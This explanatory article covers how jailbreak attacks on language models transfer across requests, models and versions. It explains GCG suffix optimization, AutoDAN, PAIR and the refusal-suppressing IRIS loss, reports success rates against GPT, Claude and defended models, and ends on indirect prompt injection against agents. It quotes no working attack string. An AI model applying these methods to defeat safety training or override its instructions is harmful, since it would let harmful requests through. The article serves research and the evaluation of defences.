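# How optimized token suffixes and natural-language jailbreaks transfer across language models and versions

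## What are the two kinds of jailbreak, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, such as a request for malware or a phishing email. A semantic jailbreak works through readable meaning. Chatbot users write many of these by hand, telling the model to play a character who has no rules, setting the request inside a story, or passing it off as a coding exercise. A suffix attack appends a short run of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) chosen by an optimizer. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that searches for tokens that make a model start to comply when they are placed after a harmful request. The resulting suffix is mostly gibberish to a human reader.

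An attack transfers when it is developed on one model, the source model, and also works on another, the target model. Transfer matters in practice because the companies behind the best-known chatbots keep their models' internals private, so outsiders can't run an optimizer on them directly. They can instead run it on a freely downloadable model and paste the result into the private one. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists this as a feasible way to attack closed systems.

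Whether an attack transfers is also evidence of what it exploits. If one string of gibberish breaks several models from different companies, those models probably share a weakness, which may come from similar data, training methods or internal representations. If the string breaks only one model, it more likely exploits a quirk specific to that model's weights, tokenizer or training.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

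Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, using huge quantities of writing from the internet. Some of that writing is vile or dangerous, and the model learns to produce more of the same. In post-training, the developers train the model further on example conversations, and on ratings that people or other models give to its answers, until it behaves like a helpful assistant that declines certain requests, though it keeps the ability to produce harmful text. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), whose *HarmBench* benchmark tests 18 attack methods against 33 models, write that this training often gives the model a refusal mechanism, by which it identifies a request as harmful and declines it.

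Models vary a good deal in how firmly they refuse harmful requests. Meta put its Llama 2 Chat models through several rounds of manual red teaming, in which people attack a model to find faults that its developers can then train away. According to Mazeika and colleagues, Mistral 7B Instruct had no specific safety training but still refused the most egregious requests.

Researchers can find part of this mechanism inside a model. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, its activations. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, use a recipe from earlier work by Arditi and colleagues. They feed the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activations at the last token of each, and subtract one average from the other:

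refusal direction = mean activation (harmful requests) − mean activation (harmless requests)

The result is a single direction in the model's activation space. Adding it while the model reads a harmless request makes the model refuse, and subtracting it while the model reads a harmful one suppresses refusal.

Refusing a plain harmful request and withstanding a jailbreak are rather different abilities. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, helped with 3.67% of plain harmful requests when it had no extra defence. Nine jailbreak methods had an average success rate of 34% against their undefended test agent, and the most successful reached 76%. The gap is large, but the comparison is rough because the jailbreaks were tested on a different set of requests.

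### Tokens and access

A language model processes text as tokens rather than letters. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A component called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens and looks each one up in a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, x_1, …, x_n, the model assigns each vocabulary entry a probability of being the next token, written p(x_{n+1} | x_1, …, x_n). It generates a reply one token at a time from these probabilities.

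Different model families often have different tokenizers. The optimizer picks a suffix's tokens from the source model's vocabulary, but the attacker sends the suffix to the target model as text. The target's tokenizer may split that text differently, producing a token sequence the optimizer never tried. An English sentence may also be split differently, but its meaning stays the same. On the face of it, then, suffixes should transfer poorly.

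The attacker also controls only part of what the model reads. A chat service puts the user's message in a larger prompt that includes markers showing who is speaking and usually a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, classifies attackers by their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, architecture and gradients. The gradients are useful for a suffix attack because they estimate how a small change to the input would raise or lower a chosen score, which helps an optimizer decide which tokens to swap. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read replies. A gray-box attacker typically also gets the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access to it, while customers of a commercial service have black-box access, or gray-box access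 if the service reports probabilities.

### How people find jailbreaks, and what the jailbreaks look like

The literature tends to conflate how an attack was found with what form it takes. An attack can be found by hand, with the help of another language model, by automated search, or by following gradients. Its form can be unreadable tokens or meaningful text. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) divides attacks into token-level and prompt-level, which is mostly a distinction of form. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) divides them by origin into prompts from white-box optimization, hand-made templates, and prompts written by a language model.

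Most of the time the two divisions agree, because gradient search usually yields gibberish and people usually write sentences. AutoDAN is where they come apart. It starts from jailbreaks that people wrote and evolves them with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the variants that score best, recombines them and repeats. Both Mia and colleagues and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) class it as a white-box attack, next to GCG, the gradient method of Zou and colleagues. Yet its output is meaningful text, like a persona prompt. (AutoDAN was also the attack that reached 76% in the test by Mia and colleagues.)

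| Attack | How its text comes about | Form |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) | Gradient search on a model whose weights the attacker has | Unreadable tokens after the request |
| AutoDAN | Genetic search with white-box access, starting from hand-written jailbreaks | Meaningful text |
| PAIR | An attacker model rewrites the prompt after each reply from the target, with black-box access | Meaningful text |
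| Hand-written personas | People write them and pass them around | Meaningful text that gives the model a character to play |
| Disguised tasks, such as CodeAttack | Researchers design a template by hand | Meaningful text that presents the request as, say, code to complete |

The only unreadable entry in the table is also the only one that comes from gradients, which makes the two kinds of jailbreak hard to compare. If personas transfer better than GCG suffixes, the reason may be that they are readable or that nobody fitted them to one model's gradients. AutoDAN helps separate these explanations because it is readable but also fitted to a particular model.

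Semantic jailbreaks work in different ways. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts prompt-based attacks into seven families by mechanism, including impersonation and fiction, persuasion, and encoding. NIST gives two broader explanations for handwritten attacks. The first is competing objectives, where an attack such as a persona sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalization, where the request takes a form that the model can interpret but that its safety training did not cover, such as a rare language.

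Encodings fit the scheme least well. A request in Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits, looks like noise to a person, but a capable model can decode it and respond to its meaning. We can't assume that a GCG suffix carries meaning in the same way.

### Three things an attack can transfer across

An attack text can carry over to other requests, to other models, or to later versions of the same model.

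Ball and colleagues use the term intra-model transfer for transfer across requests, in which somebody optimizes a suffix for one request, the source prompt, and tries it on another, the target prompt, with the same model. An attack text that works on many requests to the same model is universal. To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix over 25 harmful requests at once and then tested it on 100 others.

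Ball and colleagues call transfer across models inter-model transfer. A jailbreak can work across many requests without working across many models, and the reverse is also possible. One suffix might get a single model to comply with nearly every request and fail on every other model, while another might work for only one request but on a dozen models.

Transfer across versions is easy to overlook, because a product name such as GPT-4 covers a series of models released on different dates. Mazeika and colleagues treated two dated versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and two of GPT-4 as four separate targets. They left out the March 2023 versions because OpenAI had not guaranteed to keep them available past June 2024. Once a developer retires a closed model, researchers can no longer check old results on it.

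Each of these leaves open what the attacker carries over. It can be either an attack instance or an attack method, as defined in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). An attack instance is a transformation that turns a plain request P into a new prompt P′, for example by adding a particular suffix. An attack method is a process that takes a model, some practice requests and a way of scoring replies, and produces a set of such transformations.

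In fixed-prompt transfer, the attacker sends the same attack text to a new model or version. In method transfer, the attacker reruns the same procedure to produce new text for that target. Chouldechova and colleagues use "transfer" only for attacks built on one model and tried on another, and would call the rerun a direct attack on the new target.

Fixed-prompt transfer and method transfer can have opposite results for the same pair of models. Suppose a suffix found on an old version fails on a new one, but a fresh search on the new version finds another suffix within an hour. The method has transferred even though the prompt has not, and the update has blocked one string while leaving the model as open to suffix attacks as before. If the fresh search also fails, the new version is harder to attack by that procedure, which is a much stronger finding than the failure of one old suffix.

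An attacker can rerun PAIR on any commercial model, because it requires only sending prompts and reading replies. Rerunning GCG requires gradients, which closed models do not expose. In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues could therefore run PAIR afresh on GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, but for GCG they had only suffixes optimized on other models. Their results for these models compare method transfer for PAIR with fixed-prompt transfer for GCG.

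### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of test requests on which the attack obtains a reply judged harmful. With N requests it is

ASR = (1/N) × Σ J(reply to request i)

where J is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. J stands for the judge, the rule, person or model that decides. A crude judge searches the reply for stock phrases of refusal. Ball and colleagues used a large language model, Llama-3-Instruct-70B, and found that it agreed with human raters 98.65% of the time. Judges also need a standard to apply, and the one in HarmBench is whether the model clearly tried to do what the request asked. Malware that does not run still counts. This keeps a model's competence out of a measurement of its safety, though it also means that an ASR is no estimate of how much real harm the replies could do.

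An ASR is hard to interpret without a no-attack baseline, which is the success rate of the plain request on the same model with the same number of tries. On HarmBench's standard requests, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with none of the plain requests, while Zephyr 7B, whose developers did not train it to avoid harmful outputs, complied with 83%. Suffixes that Mazeika and colleagues optimized on other models scored 78.6% on Zephyr, which is below its baseline, so that high score is not evidence of transfer.

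In a hypothetical example, a researcher optimizes a suffix on model A and tests it on 100 harmful requests. The judge counts 90 successes, so the attack success rate (ASR) on the source model is 90%. She then sends the same 100 prompts, with the suffix, to model B and gets 12 successes, an ASR of 12% on the target. Without the suffix, 5 of the requests succeed on model B, so the suffix raises the target's ASR by 7 percentage points over the 5% baseline.

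A seven-point difference on 100 requests could plausibly be due to chance, since its standard error would be about 4 points if the two runs on B were independent samples. She could also drop the requests that succeed without any suffix, as Ball and colleagues do in their plots of transfer. If all 5 of those also succeeded with the suffix, 7 of the remaining 95 requests (7.4%) are new successes.

Now suppose B's weights are open. She runs the optimizer again on B, and the new suffix succeeds on 80 of the 100 requests. The fixed-prompt gain on B is still 7 points, while the gain from rerunning the method is 75 points. A paper that reported only the 12% success rate would make B look safe.

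Comparing a suffix with the baseline can be misleading if they get different numbers of tries. Most models pick their tokens partly at random, so a request refused once may be answered on the next try. A request with probability p of succeeding on a single try succeeds at least once in K independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. If every plain request to B had a 5% chance on each try, about 40% would succeed at least once in ten tries. If the researcher had allowed ten tries per request with her suffix and still got only 12 successes, the suffix would have made B harder to jailbreak than it was without one.

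## How is a suffix optimized, and what did the first transfer results show?

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) optimizes a suffix by changing one token at a time, keeping the changes that make the source model more likely to begin its reply with agreement. Zou and colleagues combined the gradient-guided token swaps of earlier programs such as HotFlip and AutoPrompt with a technique known to people who wrote jailbreaks by hand, which was to get the model to begin with "Sure".

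### The number the optimizer lowers

An optimizer needs a number to improve, and the harmfulness of a reply is an awkward one, because measuring it means generating a whole reply and judging it. GCG uses a stand-in. For each harmful request the attacker writes an affirmative opening that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is a phishing email". The loss measures how unlikely the model is to begin that way:

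loss(s) = −log p(opening | request + s)

Here s is the suffix, and p is the product of the probabilities of the opening's tokens, each given everything before it. An opening with probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one with probability 0.001 has a loss of about 6.9.

The method relies on a model continuing to comply once it has started. Zou and colleagues did not optimize for one complete harmful answer, because a request has many possible answers and a suffix fitted to one of them would not work for other requests. They also did not target only the first token, because a suffix meaning "never mind, tell me a joke" would get a "Sure" with nothing harmful after it.

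A low loss still doesn't guarantee a jailbreak. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) points out that the model may produce the opening and then refuse. *AmpleGCG* (2024) found another problem on Llama 2 7B Chat. Some suffixes had a low loss overall but a high loss on the first token, so the model said "Sorry" even though it would have continued as intended after "Sure".

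### Why gradients can only suggest swaps

Tokens are discrete: an attacker can replace one with another but can't shift it slightly. Gradients describe the effect of slight shifts, so GCG needs a trick, which *ADAPT* (2026) lays out plainly. A model normally looks up each token's vector in a table. Multiplying the table by a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place gives the same vector, and that multiplication has a gradient. The gradient g contains one number for every vocabulary entry at each position in the suffix. The estimated effect of replacing token a with token v is

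estimated change in loss = g_v − g_a

This is a linear estimate, which is reliable for tiny steps, but swapping a whole token is a large step. According to *TAO-Attack* (2026), the ranking also mixes up direction and distance, so a distant token partly in the wrong direction can rank above a nearby one in the right direction.

GCG therefore uses the gradient to list the most promising replacements at every position. It then draws a random sample of single swaps from those lists and runs the model on each one to get its real loss. It puts the swap with the lowest real loss into the suffix and repeats the process. The published algorithm doesn't compare the candidates with the current suffix, so the loss can rise for a step.

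Testing candidate token swaps seems to matter more than suggesting them precisely. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a version of GCG that replaces the true gradient with a predicted one. The prediction need not be exact because the method still uses real losses to choose the swap. Nurlanov and colleagues dropped gradients altogether. With the same suffix length and number of tests, their simplified random search succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama 2 7B, against 45% for GCG, a gap within the error bars.

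The choice of which token replacements to test also affects how well a suffix works. At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there, while GCG compares replacements across all positions. When Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tests per step and optimized a single suffix for many requests, AutoPrompt's suffix worked on 35% of new requests to Llama 2 7B Chat and GCG's worked on 84%.

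### One step on a harmless example

Suppose somebody wants a small model to answer "Name a fruit" with "Banana" and may add three words after the request. Each word is one token. The current words are "lamp river seven", and the loss is 3.0, which means a 5% chance of "Banana". The gradient suggests four swaps, and the optimizer tests them all. (The numbers are invented.)

| Swap | Loss predicted from the gradient | Real loss |
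|---|---|---|
| lamp → violin | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| river → monkey | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| lamp → yellow | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| seven → peel | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The gradient predicts the best result for "violin", which actually gives the worst. An optimizer that relied on the gradient alone would have picked it and cut the chance of "Banana" to about 3%. GCG keeps "peel" instead, so the words become "lamp river peel" and the chance rises to 30%. The gradient was still useful, because three of the four candidates it identified from the whole vocabulary lowered the loss.

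"Monkey" and "yellow" would also have helped, but GCG discards them. The next step computes a new gradient around "lamp river peel", which may or may not suggest them again. The loss does not favour readable text, so after hundreds of steps a suffix usually looks like gibberish.

### One suffix for many requests and several models

To make a suffix universal, the attacker adds up the losses for several requests. To make it transferable, the attacker also adds them up over several source models:

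total loss(s) = Σ over models m, Σ over requests j, of −log p_m(opening_j | request_j + s)

The suffix s is the same in every term, but each request has its own affirmative opening. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They also limited the size of each request's gradient before summing them, so that no single request dominated the choice of swaps.

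On Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, a suffix built this way from 25 requests worked on 98 of 100 new ones. On Llama 2 7B Chat the figure was 84%, compared with 56% when GCG built a separate suffix for each request. This may be because a token that helps with 25 requests at once is less likely to be helping by chance.

When the losses are summed, the optimizer keeps working on requests the suffix has already broken, because their loss is still above zero, while harder requests lag behind. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tried to fix this by running many short searches instead of one long one and choosing among the results partly by the loss on the hardest requests. GCG's success rate on its source model, Llama 2 7B Chat, rose from 43.7% to 78.7%.

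Adding gradients across models requires a shared vocabulary, since each gradient has one entry per token. Vicuna and Guanaco, the two families of source model in the 2023 transfer experiment, share one because both are fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA. Nurlanov and colleagues avoid this requirement by keeping each candidate as plain text. Each source model splits the text with its own tokenizer and returns a loss, and the search adds up the losses without needing gradients.

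### How a suffix can work on a model with another tokenizer

The attacker sends text, so the optimized tokens must form a sequence that the tokenizer can produce from text, and some don't. For instance, the tokenizer may merge the end of the request with the start of the suffix, producing a sequence the optimizer never scored. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) reports a stricter check for impossible sequences, which caught 2% more of them than existing code and affected 94% of 3,000 GCG runs.

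A different tokenizer in the target model damages the suffix less than one might expect. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) found in *Adversarial Tokenization* that models trained on only one way of splitting text understand much of its meaning when it is split differently. For example, Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but the model still understands "peng" and "uin".

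This helps a suffix only to the extent that the suffix has meaning to preserve, and some have a little. One that Zou and colleagues found contained a readable English instruction about how to open the reply, which nearly describes the loss. They noticed such fragments more often when they optimized over several requests and models, though they call this anecdotal. A suffix that depends on an odd token in the source model's vocabulary probably won't transfer to a model with a different tokenizer.

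### The 2023 transfer experiment

Zou and colleagues made three suffixes from the same 25 requests. They optimized two on Vicuna 7B and 13B together, from different random seeds, and the third on those two models plus Guanaco 7B and 13B. To test fixed-prompt transfer, they added the unchanged suffixes to 388 harmful requests not used in the optimization and sent the combined prompts to commercial models, including the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Claude 1 (the Claude Instant version), Claude 2 and Google's PaLM-2.

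Success rates, in percent of the 388 requests, were as follows.

| What the attacker sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request plus an instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One suffix from Vicuna (the better of two) | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
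| Three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Ensemble: any of four suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The single-suffix rows show how well one string transfers. On GPT-3.5, the suffix optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded on 47.4% of requests, against 1.8% for the plain request. Most of the other effects outside the Claude 2 column were also large. GPT-4 had the highest no-attack baseline, so its gain from the same suffix was smaller, about 21 points.

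In the ensemble row, the attacker tries the three short suffixes and the joined one in turn, and a request counts as a success if any of the four works. This is a reasonable measure of risk, since a real attacker can try four times, but 86.6% isn't the success rate of any single string. The suffixes also tended to succeed on the same requests. If the three GPT-4 rates in the table (34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2%) came from independent attacks, together they would have covered about 65% of requests, but the ensemble covered only 46.9%, even with a fourth suffix.

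Adding Guanaco to the source models raised the attack success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but did not help on GPT-4. Joining the suffixes together raised the rate a lot on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, where the replies were often requests for clarification. No variant exceeded 2.1% on Claude 2, or about 8 of 388 requests. Zou and colleagues thought that a content filter on Claude's chat interface might have lowered its rates, and that the GPT models might have been easier to attack because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies.

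The success rates in the PaLM-2 column are inflated relative to those for GPT and Claude, because PaLM-2 ran with random sampling and an attack counted as a success if any of eight replies was harmful. GPT and Claude ran with deterministic settings, so each prompt got one reply.

The paper's main success rates differ from section to section. The introduction gives rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a later summary gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and the table gives 86.6% and 46.9%. These differences are small compared with the gap between using one suffix and using four, but anyone quoting the results should use the table and name the row.

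It is less clear how the replies were scored. The stated standard is whether a reply makes a reasonable attempt at the request, which takes some human judgment. Yet *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes its own judge, a search for stock refusal phrases, as taken from Zou and colleagues. This method can greatly overstate success rates. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) scored GCG attacks on a small Qwen model and got a success rate of 93.3% with refusal phrases and 62.6% with GPT-4o as the judge. If the 2023 table from Zou and colleagues depends on refusal phrases, its figures are probably too high.

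These results are also limited to models from 2023. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested GCG on instructions hidden in material that AI agents read, and suffixes optimized on a small Qwen model mostly failed on models outside the Qwen family.

### Why more optimization can mean less transfer

Zou and colleagues also tested intermediate suffixes on the commercial models during the run on all four Vicuna and Guanaco models. The loss fell steeply in the first half of the run and only slightly in the second. The transfer success rate rose in the first half but dropped in the second, even though the loss was still falling.

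They interpret this as a sign of overfitting, in which a model fits its training data more closely but gets worse on new data. Here the source models act as the training data. Some swaps lower the loss by exploiting something that many models share, and others by exploiting a quirk in Vicuna's weights. Optimization doesn't distinguish between them because it uses only the source loss. If the widely shared gains are easier to find, the search exhausts them early and uses its remaining steps to exploit quirks. Some of these later swaps may replace tokens that worked on other models.

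The suffixes in the table had the lowest loss at the end of each run, so stopping earlier might have produced higher transfer rates. However, an attacker would have to query the target models to know when to stop, and the curve comes from a single run.

Other work fits this account. Nurlanov and colleagues found that longer suffixes did better on the source model while shorter ones transferred better, as one would expect if extra tokens let the optimizer fit more of the source model's quirks. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined a GCG suffix on its source, Llama 2 7B Chat, and on the 13B version of the same model. The researchers deleted parts of the prompt in turn and measured how much the model's reading of the user's intent changed. The suffix accounted for 63% of the total effect on the source and 35% on the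 13B model, where the words of the request had more influence. Swapping the two halves of the suffix cut its share on the source to 40%, so the effect depended on the order of the tokens. This was one example, and a readable PAIR prompt also lost influence on the larger model, so overfitting may not be limited to gibberish suffixes.

The evidence from transfer across requests is more mixed. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 GCG suffixes on new requests to Mistral 7B. Suffixes with a high final loss worked 71.3% of the time and those with a low loss 46.3%. This looks like overfitting to the original request, but the suffixes came from five different source models, so the gap may reflect the source model rather than the loss. When the researchers varied only the number of steps, using Mistral itself, success on new requests went from 30% after 10 steps to 36%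 after 500, with no decline. That test involved ten original requests and eight new ones, or 80 pairings if they tried every combination, so the six-point difference could easily be noise.

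## How well do suffixes transfer to other open and closed models?

The 2023 transfer experiment used only three suffixes, all from closely related source models. It showed that a suffix can transfer, but not how often one does. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) studied transfer among 13 open models and found it inconsistent. They call an optimized token sequence, such as a GCG suffix, an "adversarial trigger", and "universal" in their title means working on many models rather than on many requests.

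Meade and colleagues also compared models safety-trained by fine-tuning, which uses example conversations, with models safety-trained by preference optimization, which uses raters' preferences between replies. The preference-optimized models were significantly more robust and extremely hard to jailbreak.

A transfer can therefore fail because the suffix depends on quirks of its source model or because the target resists nearly any suffix, including one made for it. Vicuna, whose developers fine-tuned it on ChatGPT's replies, was an easy source model in 2023, and one suffix broke it on nearly every request. Meta used preference optimization on Llama 2 Chat, but GCG still broke that model on most requests, so the method does not guarantee safety. How hard a model is to jailbreak depends partly on which suffix the attacker finds.

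### Picking one suffix out of fifty

*Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2025) measured how much the choice of suffix matters. Huang, Shah and colleagues ran GCG separately on each of 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, the dataset Zou and colleagues published with GCG, to get 50 suffixes per source model. They then tested every suffix on all 50 requests and on five open models: Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna v1.5 and two versions of Mistral. They judged the responses with Llama Guard 2, Meta's classifier for safe and unsafe text.

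The same 50 suffixes have three different success rates, depending on how the rate is calculated. The first method, which is the usual way to report GCG, tests each suffix only on the request it was optimized for. The second averages over all 2,500 pairings of suffix and request. The third reports only the rate of the suffix that works on the most requests.

Suffixes had the lowest success rate when paired with their own requests, even though GCG fits each suffix to its request. When tested on the same model they were optimized on, these pairs succeeded 34% of the time on Llama 2 and 2% on Llama 3, while the best single suffix reached 88% and 18% across requests. Using the best single suffix also raised transfer rates between models. The best transfer rate rose from 22% to 82% on Mistral v0.2, from 54% to 92% on Mistral v0.1 and from 50% to 94% on Vicuna. Transfer to Llama 2 and Llama 3 improved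 but stayed fairly low.

Part of the gap arises because Huang and colleagues chose the best of 50 suffixes separately for each pair of source and target in this test, using the same 50 requests on which they reported its success. But luck can't explain most of the gap, and some suffixes really are much better than others. If all 50 had a true success rate of 22% on Mistral v0.2, the best would score about 35% on 50 requests by chance, not 82%.

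Huang and colleagues found that these good suffixes made up fewer than 10% of those they optimized for a single model and a single request. This partly explains why researchers disagree about transfer. If one suffix in ten transfers, someone who tries three at random has a 73% chance of finding none that do, and will conclude that suffixes work only on the model they were optimized for. Someone who makes fifty and keeps the best will conclude that suffixes do transfer between the same models.

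Huang and colleagues offer three reasons for the odd result that a suffix made for one request can do better on others. First, GCG stops far from the best possible suffix, so its results vary a lot from run to run. When they restarted it with ten random seeds, the suffixes differed widely in how many requests they worked on. Second, the request used for the search matters. Over those ten runs, the five best source requests gave significantly better suffixes than the five worst. Third, the loss is a poor guide. For some requests, optimizing for an affirmative opening may lead the search into a dead end that a suffix from a different request avoids. They partly checked this by changing the loss.

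### What the 76% and 48% figures measure

Their new objective, IRIS, gives a suffix a lower loss when the source model becomes more likely to give the answer it gives with its refusal direction removed. It gives a higher loss when the activations at the end of the prompt have a large component along that direction. IRIS can replace the ordinary loss in either GCG or AutoDAN.

The first tests paired each suffix with its own request and used Llama 3 as the only source. Plain GCG succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama 3 itself, 12% to Vicuna, 8% to Mistral v0.2 and none to Llama 2. With the IRIS loss, those rates rose to 58%, 82%, 90% and 8%. The new loss improved results on the source and the targets together, whereas in the later steps of the 2023 run, further gains on the source models came with worse transfer. A plausible reason is that refusal works similarly in several models, so a suffix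 that suppresses it in one has a fair chance of suppressing it in another.

For closed models, Huang and colleagues used a stricter procedure than in the open-model comparison. For each attack, they picked the suffix that did best on the 50 original requests and sent it unchanged with 50 new AdvBench requests, once each. They count only 50 replies per target, so they apparently chose the suffix based on Llama 3's replies, not the target's. The success rates, in percent, are for that one suffix per attack.

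| Attack, developed on Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 with circuit breakers | Mistral with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20 | 0 | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| GCG with the IRIS loss | 86 | 30 | 22 | 22 | 74 | 90 |
| AutoDAN | 72 | 14 | 56 | 60 | 34 | 70 |
| AutoDAN with the IRIS loss | 90 | 52 | 76 | 86 | 46 | 56 |

The paper's best-known number, 76% on GPT-4o, is the rate for a single text that the researchers selected from 50. The same text procedure gave 48% on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and 66% on the later o3-mini. With 50 requests, each of these rates has a standard error of about 6 or 7 percentage points.

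The 76% transfer rate to GPT-4o comes from adding the IRIS loss to AutoDAN, which starts from a jailbreak that a person wrote. The comparable rate for gibberish suffixes is 22%, still a large improvement on the 2% of plain GCG. The IRIS loss added 20 points to each method (from 2% to 22% for GCG and from 56% to 76% for AutoDAN), while switching from GCG to AutoDAN added 54 points under either loss. AutoDAN therefore reached most of the 76% without the refusal direction in its objective, probably because its starting text is readable.

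The ordering reverses on the two models with circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model so that its internal processing is disrupted when it begins to produce something harmful. GCG with the IRIS loss succeeded on 74% and 90% of requests to these models, against 46% and 56% for the AutoDAN version. One of the models is a retrained copy of Llama 3, the source model, so a suffix fitted to the internals of Llama 3 starts with an advantage. The other is a retrained Mistral, so that explanation applies less directly, although the undefended Mistral models were also easy targets for these suffixes.

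### The 25% against 2.5%

Huang and colleagues also tested their AdvBench suffixes on HarmBench's 200 requests, scored by HarmBench's own judge. This is a harder test because the suffixes were made for a different set of requests. One text from the AutoDAN version succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4o, down from 76% on AdvBench, and on 26% to GPT-4. On Llama 3 with circuit breakers it succeeded on 25%, which the paper's abstract compares with 2.5% for plain GCG.

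The new objective can't account for all of the tenfold difference in that comparison, because the two attacks also differ in other ways. Huang and colleagues took the 2.5% from the 2024 paper that introduced circuit breakers, where GCG had access to the defended model's weights and produced a suffix for it directly. The 25% comes from a readable text developed on undefended Llama 3 and never adjusted for the defence. Huang and colleagues also ran AutoDAN with both losses on AdvBench, where it worked on 34% of requests to the defended Llama 3 without IRIS and 46% with it.

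In this comparison, a direct search on the model did ten times worse than a text carried over from a different model, although one would expect it to do better. A low success rate for GCG run directly on a model shows only that this search failed, and the search often fails for reasons unrelated to the model's safety. Huang and colleagues recommend that evaluators try all the suffixes they have, including those from other requests and other models, before calling a defence strong.

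### What fifty tries add

The same paper also reports success rates when the attacker tries all 50 suffixes on each request and counts the request as a success if any suffix works. For the AutoDAN version of IRIS on AdvBench, the rate rises from 48% to 82% on o1-preview, from 54% to 88% on o1-mini, and from 66% to 78% on o3-mini. On HarmBench, the rate for the defended Llama 3 rises from 25% to 65%.

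Extra attempts help much less than they would if they were independent. Fifty independent attempts with a 10% chance each would succeed on more than 99% of requests, but o1-preview still refused 18% of requests after all fifty attempts. The suffixes tend to fail on the same requests, as the three suffixes from 2023 did.

Trying fifty plain GCG suffixes instead of one raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo from 20% to 70%. On GPT-4o the rate stayed at 2%, or one request out of 50, and on o3-mini none of the fifty worked on any request. Trying more suffixes can make up for picking a bad one, but apparently none of the fifty worked well on GPT-4o.

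The IRIS loss also matters less when the attacker has many tries. With fifty tries on GPT-4o, SCAV, an earlier attack based on AutoDAN that also uses the source model's internal activations, reached a 92% success rate, compared with 86% for IRIS. IRIS is better when the attacker has one try, reaching 66% on o3-mini against 40% for SCAV. This fits its design goal of finding a single text that works on nearly everything, which is less useful to an attacker who can send fifty different ones.

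Two things may have lowered all of these rates. The judge, Llama Guard 2, tends to miss harmful replies in foreign languages or code, which IRIS texts sometimes elicit. Huang and colleagues estimate that it misses successes two to three times as often for IRIS as for the GCG and AutoDAN attacks. OpenAI's interface for o1 also seems to have filtered some prompts before they reached the model, so those refusals may not come from the model's training.

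### Planted instructions and the models of 2025

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026), tested GCG on newer closed models, but for prompt injection rather than jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get content that the model has learned to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides an instruction in an email, document or web page that an AI agent reads while doing a task for the user. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the instruction.

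The difference affects what a low success rate means. The hidden instruction may be an ordinary task, such as sending an email, that the agent would do if its user asked. To resist the attack, the model needs to recognize that the instruction comes from the wrong place, which is a different skill from recognizing a harmful request. An attack can also fail because the agent calls the wrong software tool or gets the details wrong. But the scoring is cleaner than in most jailbreak tests, because no model has to judge a reply. AgentDojo, the simulated office and banking environment that the researchers used, checks whether the email went out or the money moved.

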